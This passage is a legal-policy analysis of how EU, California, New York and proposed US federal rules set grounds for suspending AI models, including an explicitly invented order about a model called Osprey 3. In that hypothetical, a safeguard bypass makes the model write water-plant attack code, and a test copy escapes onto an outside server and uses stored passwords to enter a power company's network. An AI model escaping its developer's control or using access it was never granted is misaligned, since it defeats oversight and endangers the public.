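The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. If a changed ground reduced trust from 50 percent to 28 percent, the same drop as for abandoning a threat, researchers would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A 12-point drop would require about 265 in each group, and a 6-point drop more than 1,000. Researchers can easily recruit that many members of the public. They might find 225 lawyers, compliance officers and investors who work with AI companies, enough for three groups of 75, but with that sample they could reliably detect only a large effect. Sitting judges would be even harder to recruit, and former law clerks would be an imperfect substitute.

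Such an experiment would measure how people react to a changed ground, but not whether their reaction is justified. To judge that, researchers would need to know how often honest and dishonest officials change their reasons. They could estimate this in a laboratory game in which some participants play the regulator, learn privately whether a danger is real, and earn a bonus for every restriction they impose. The researchers could count how often players with honest and dishonest reasons switched grounds or cited new evidence, and use those rates to replace the invented ones in the probability example. However, players competing for a few dollars would not face the pressures on an agency head, so the real rates might be quite different.

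## How AI laws and company policies set the grounds for action in advance

Legislators can limit how freely officials change their reasons for acting by deciding beforehand which reasons will count. As of early December 2026, European Union law lets a regulator take a general-purpose AI model off the market. California and New York laws penalize developers but do not give officials that power, while several bills before Congress would. These laws and bills differ in what officials must show, whom they must persuade and how long a restriction can last.

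### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models have applied since August 2. Most of its rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. Amendments postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

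Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission request measures from a developer "where necessary and appropriate". It can request safeguards when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the article gives no specific ground for doing so. Read literally, the harshest measure is therefore subject only to the vaguer "necessary and appropriate" standard. Lawfare describes withdrawal as the most extreme response to noncompliance or serious systemic risk. The Commission will probably treat it that way too, and would still have to state its reasons.

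Officials may resolve a case without formally finding an infringement. A European Commission FAQ says the AI Office's first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues." In a more formal dialogue under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without such a finding. Settling is quick, but competitors may learn what a company promised without learning exactly what it did wrong.

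### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The company's own wording is therefore often the ground for action. A developer can hardly complain that a standard it wrote surprised it, but it can also reduce its legal risk by promising little.

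California's *SB 53* requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to its legislative digest, the bill exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders will have trouble finding out what officials knew when they decided to sue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same frameworks as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York could therefore announce a new general standard before enforcing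 it.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found four recurring measures: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Governments have thus largely agreed on what developers should do, but not on when officials may stop a model.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, but the details here come from the July text (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

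Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. "Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending".

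In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. Every order would have to identify the model, describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", and state the restrictions, the deadline for complying and the criteria for lifting the order. The Secretary would have to lift the order if the developer met those criteria.

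A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding that states its factual basis and principal reasons. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". Officials who had changed their minds about the danger could say so in a dated document at each renewal.

The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer. If the developer waited until day 10 and the Secretary took the full 30 days to rule, officials would have only five days left to issue a final order.

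The text has three gaps that matter when officials change their reasons. The first is that courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The only exception is for claims that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, which might not cover a company's claim of retaliation. An order as short as the June export controls, which lasted 18 days, could end before any court reviewed it.

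The Secretary would also not be required to publish provisional orders, only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Committees of Congress would get provisional orders within three days, but the public might not learn the original reason for one until the Secretary published a notice that the reason no longer applied.

The last gap is in the clause that makes Section 8 the only route for federal restrictions imposed "in whole or in substantial part" on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office likewise describes Section 8 as the exclusive means of restricting a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". An official who cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Commerce did in June, could try to avoid the hearing, the expiry date and the duty to state conditions by arguing that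 the section did not apply. A court could prevent this, but it would have to investigate whether the stated ground was a pretext.

Other bills would let the federal government stop a model. Representative Ted Lieu's would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that combined a duty of care for developers with a power to block unsafe models. The negotiations had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

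In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three serious proposals: the revised FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing system, an agency can keep a model off the market just by not deciding, so a licensing law needs to set a deadline for the decision as well as require the agency to give reasons.

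### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had its own proposal, a confidential draft that Politico published on October 16. The draft requires a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm as large as in the FRONTIER Act, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The main difference is that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

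The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who check models. It would also have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, as reported in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

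The draft is a strong safeguard against shifting reasons. Government lawyers would have to state their ground in a petition before the restriction began, and the judge would not have to defer to them. Anthropic has an obvious stake, since it would be one of the companies facing such petitions and had just been through two disputes with the government.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role by comparing it to urgent cases in occupational safety and chemical regulation. He said the power to halt a model needed protection from abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, because some mistakes with advanced AI cannot be undone. Mowshowitz wants the government to take a model down first and argue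 later, through a formal procedure that a company can quickly challenge in court.

Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, Commerce could repeat the June order without going to a judge first, and the draft would have the same weakness as the FRONTIER Act.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Ground | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
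| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force for general-purpose models | Measures that are "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission |
| SB 53 | In force | Breach of the law or of the company's own framework; penalties only | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | New York's new office and Attorney General enforce it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed, since revised | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders |
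| Anthropic's draft | Circulated; Anthropic plans changes | Foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale | A federal court, if Commerce asks |

### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Company safety policies also set grounds for action in advance, but the company writes the threshold, decides whether it has been met and can change it. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, for example, applies if the company would "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate. That wording gave Anthropic some choice about which evidence to use when it applied the threshold in November.

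When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalize practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. The law therefore gives company policies some legal force. It also requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework, as would the July text of the FRONTIER Act. This requirement exposes a company that quietly loosens a threshold, but not one that keeps the wording and reaches a different finding under it, as Anthropic did.

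### Precise and broad wording

The most precise thresholds in these texts are based on computing power. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer can work out in advance whether it is covered, but the number is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. LawAI, a research organization that studies AI law, warned California in its comments on a draft report that such a threshold can cover too few models, because better training techniques make smaller models more capable, and too many, as systems that once seemed alarming become ordinary. It urged legislators to build in a way to update the threshold.

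The July FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so they could exempt large harmless models but could not add a small dangerous one. Anthropic's June framework sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and Anthropic (2026) suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

The limit of 50 people is less exact than it looks, because officials have to predict the harm and the bill does not define how likely a "material" risk must be. Suppose they think one model has a 60 percent chance of helping someone injure 40 people, and another a 1 percent chance of helping someone injure 5,000. The expected number of victims is 24 for the first and 50 for the second. The first model falls outside the definition even if the attack is certain, while the second falls inside it only if a 1 percent risk is material, which officials could argue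 either way.

The definition also misses some large harms. A model that helped a thousand thieves steal $2 million each would cause $2 billion in losses without any single incident reaching $1 billion. Officials who feared this would have to find another legal power or misdescribe the danger, and misdescribing it can turn an honest concern into a pretext.

Broad wording, by contrast, gives officials little need to change grounds, but developers cannot tell from it what to fix. The export regulation that Commerce cited in June uses the phrase "unacceptable risk", which would cover the thieves, the water supply and nearly anything else. The phrase "credible evidence" in the Ralls order is similarly broad.

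A legislature can combine a broad power with a duty to be specific when using it. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring a factual basis and, if the Secretary has published testing methods, an assessment that applies them before any final order. A Secretary who publishes no methods therefore has more freedom than one who does, much as the FDA was in a stronger position in court because it had given e-cigarette makers only vague guidance.

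### An invented decision notice

The notice below is invented, as are the model Osprey 3 and its developer, Brightwater. The notice assumes that Congress has enacted the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Part of the notice | Wording |
|---|---|
| Decision | On September 7 the Secretary of Commerce suspends public access to Osprey 3. Brightwater must comply within 12 hours. Its staff may go on using the model. |
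| Power used | Section 8(e), provisional order |
| Ground | Osprey 3 helps users attack the control software of water treatment plants. An attack could seriously injure more than 50 people. |
| Dated evidence | September 4: a bypass of the safeguards produced working attack code in 31 of 40 attempts. September 5: a second laboratory got the same result. |
| Not yet checked | Whether the same code is already public, and whether other developers' models produce it. Officials will report on both by September 28. |
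| Milder measures considered | A filter on the topic failed the same test. Checking customers' identities would take Brightwater three weeks. |
| Notice given | Officials showed Brightwater the evidence on September 6 and heard its reply. |
| Expiry | October 22 |
| Condition for lifting | The bypass works in no more than 1 of 200 attempts, or the software's maker confirms that plants have installed a repair. |
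| Withheld | The wording of the bypass and the names of the plants, which would help attackers |
| Who may see the rest | Brightwater, the hearing officer, the committees of Congress and any judge in the case |

Two parts go beyond the bill. The July text does not require officials to consider milder measures, although Section 3252, the Pentagon's statute, does. It also does not require them to list what they have not checked. Including that list is a small burden, and it makes a later correction look like the result of a promised check instead of an embarrassment. Commerce should also publish everything except the withheld details on September 7, though the bill would not require this.

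### When the ground fails on day 10

On September 17, Brightwater asks for a hearing and submits a conference paper from August that contains nearly the same attack code. The bill does not count help that is publicly available, so this ground for action fails. The same day, Brightwater reports an accident from September 15, when a copy of Osprey 3 in an internal test got onto an outside server and used stored passwords to log in to a power company's network. The public version has no access to passwords or outside networks.

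A Commerce spokesman could say that the suspension stands because Brightwater has lost control of its model. That may be true, but the September 7 order would then restrict the wrong thing. It would still keep the public from using a version that had no part in the escape, while letting Brightwater continue the tests that led to it. If Brightwater met the condition about water plants, the Secretary would have to lift the order even with the escaped copy still running. In court, Commerce could not use an event of September 15 to justify a decision of September 7.

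A new decision avoids these problems. On September 17 the Secretary withdraws the first order, explaining that the code was already public. A second provisional order, dated the same day, bans tests that connect Osprey 3 to outside networks. It cites the September 15 logs and expires on November 1, or earlier if Brightwater finds and deletes every outside copy and passes a containment test. The orders show Brightwater what it now has to do and other developers that the first concern was mistaken.

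Officials would have to rewrite the order while also trying to find the escaped copy. The bill reduces this burden by accepting a preliminary basis and letting the Secretary skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent. The decision is harder when officials strongly suspect a second danger from public use but cannot yet document it. If they withdraw the first order, as they should, the public may have access to a dangerous model for several days. Officials with some evidence should serve the second order before withdrawing the first, to avoid a gap. If they have only a suspicion, the public has to bear that risk, because otherwise any suspicion would be enough to keep a failed order in force. Under Anthropic's draft the gap could be longer, since Commerce would need to persuade a judge a second time.

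A new decision also disadvantages the developer because the 45 days start again. Brightwater could spend 55 days under provisional orders without reaching a judge. To prevent a chain of such orders, the July text requires "materially different" facts for each new one covering substantially similar activity. But the facts can be old as long as they differ from those behind the earlier order, so an official could leave an old complaint out of the first order and use it for the second.

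Developers face a stricter rule than the Secretary does. When a company asks a second time to have an order lifted, the Secretary may dismiss the request unless it relies substantially on facts that arose after the first request or were not reasonably available then. Applying the same test to the Secretary would still allow the September 17 order, because the escape happened after September 7, but would stop officials from holding back a second reason for later.
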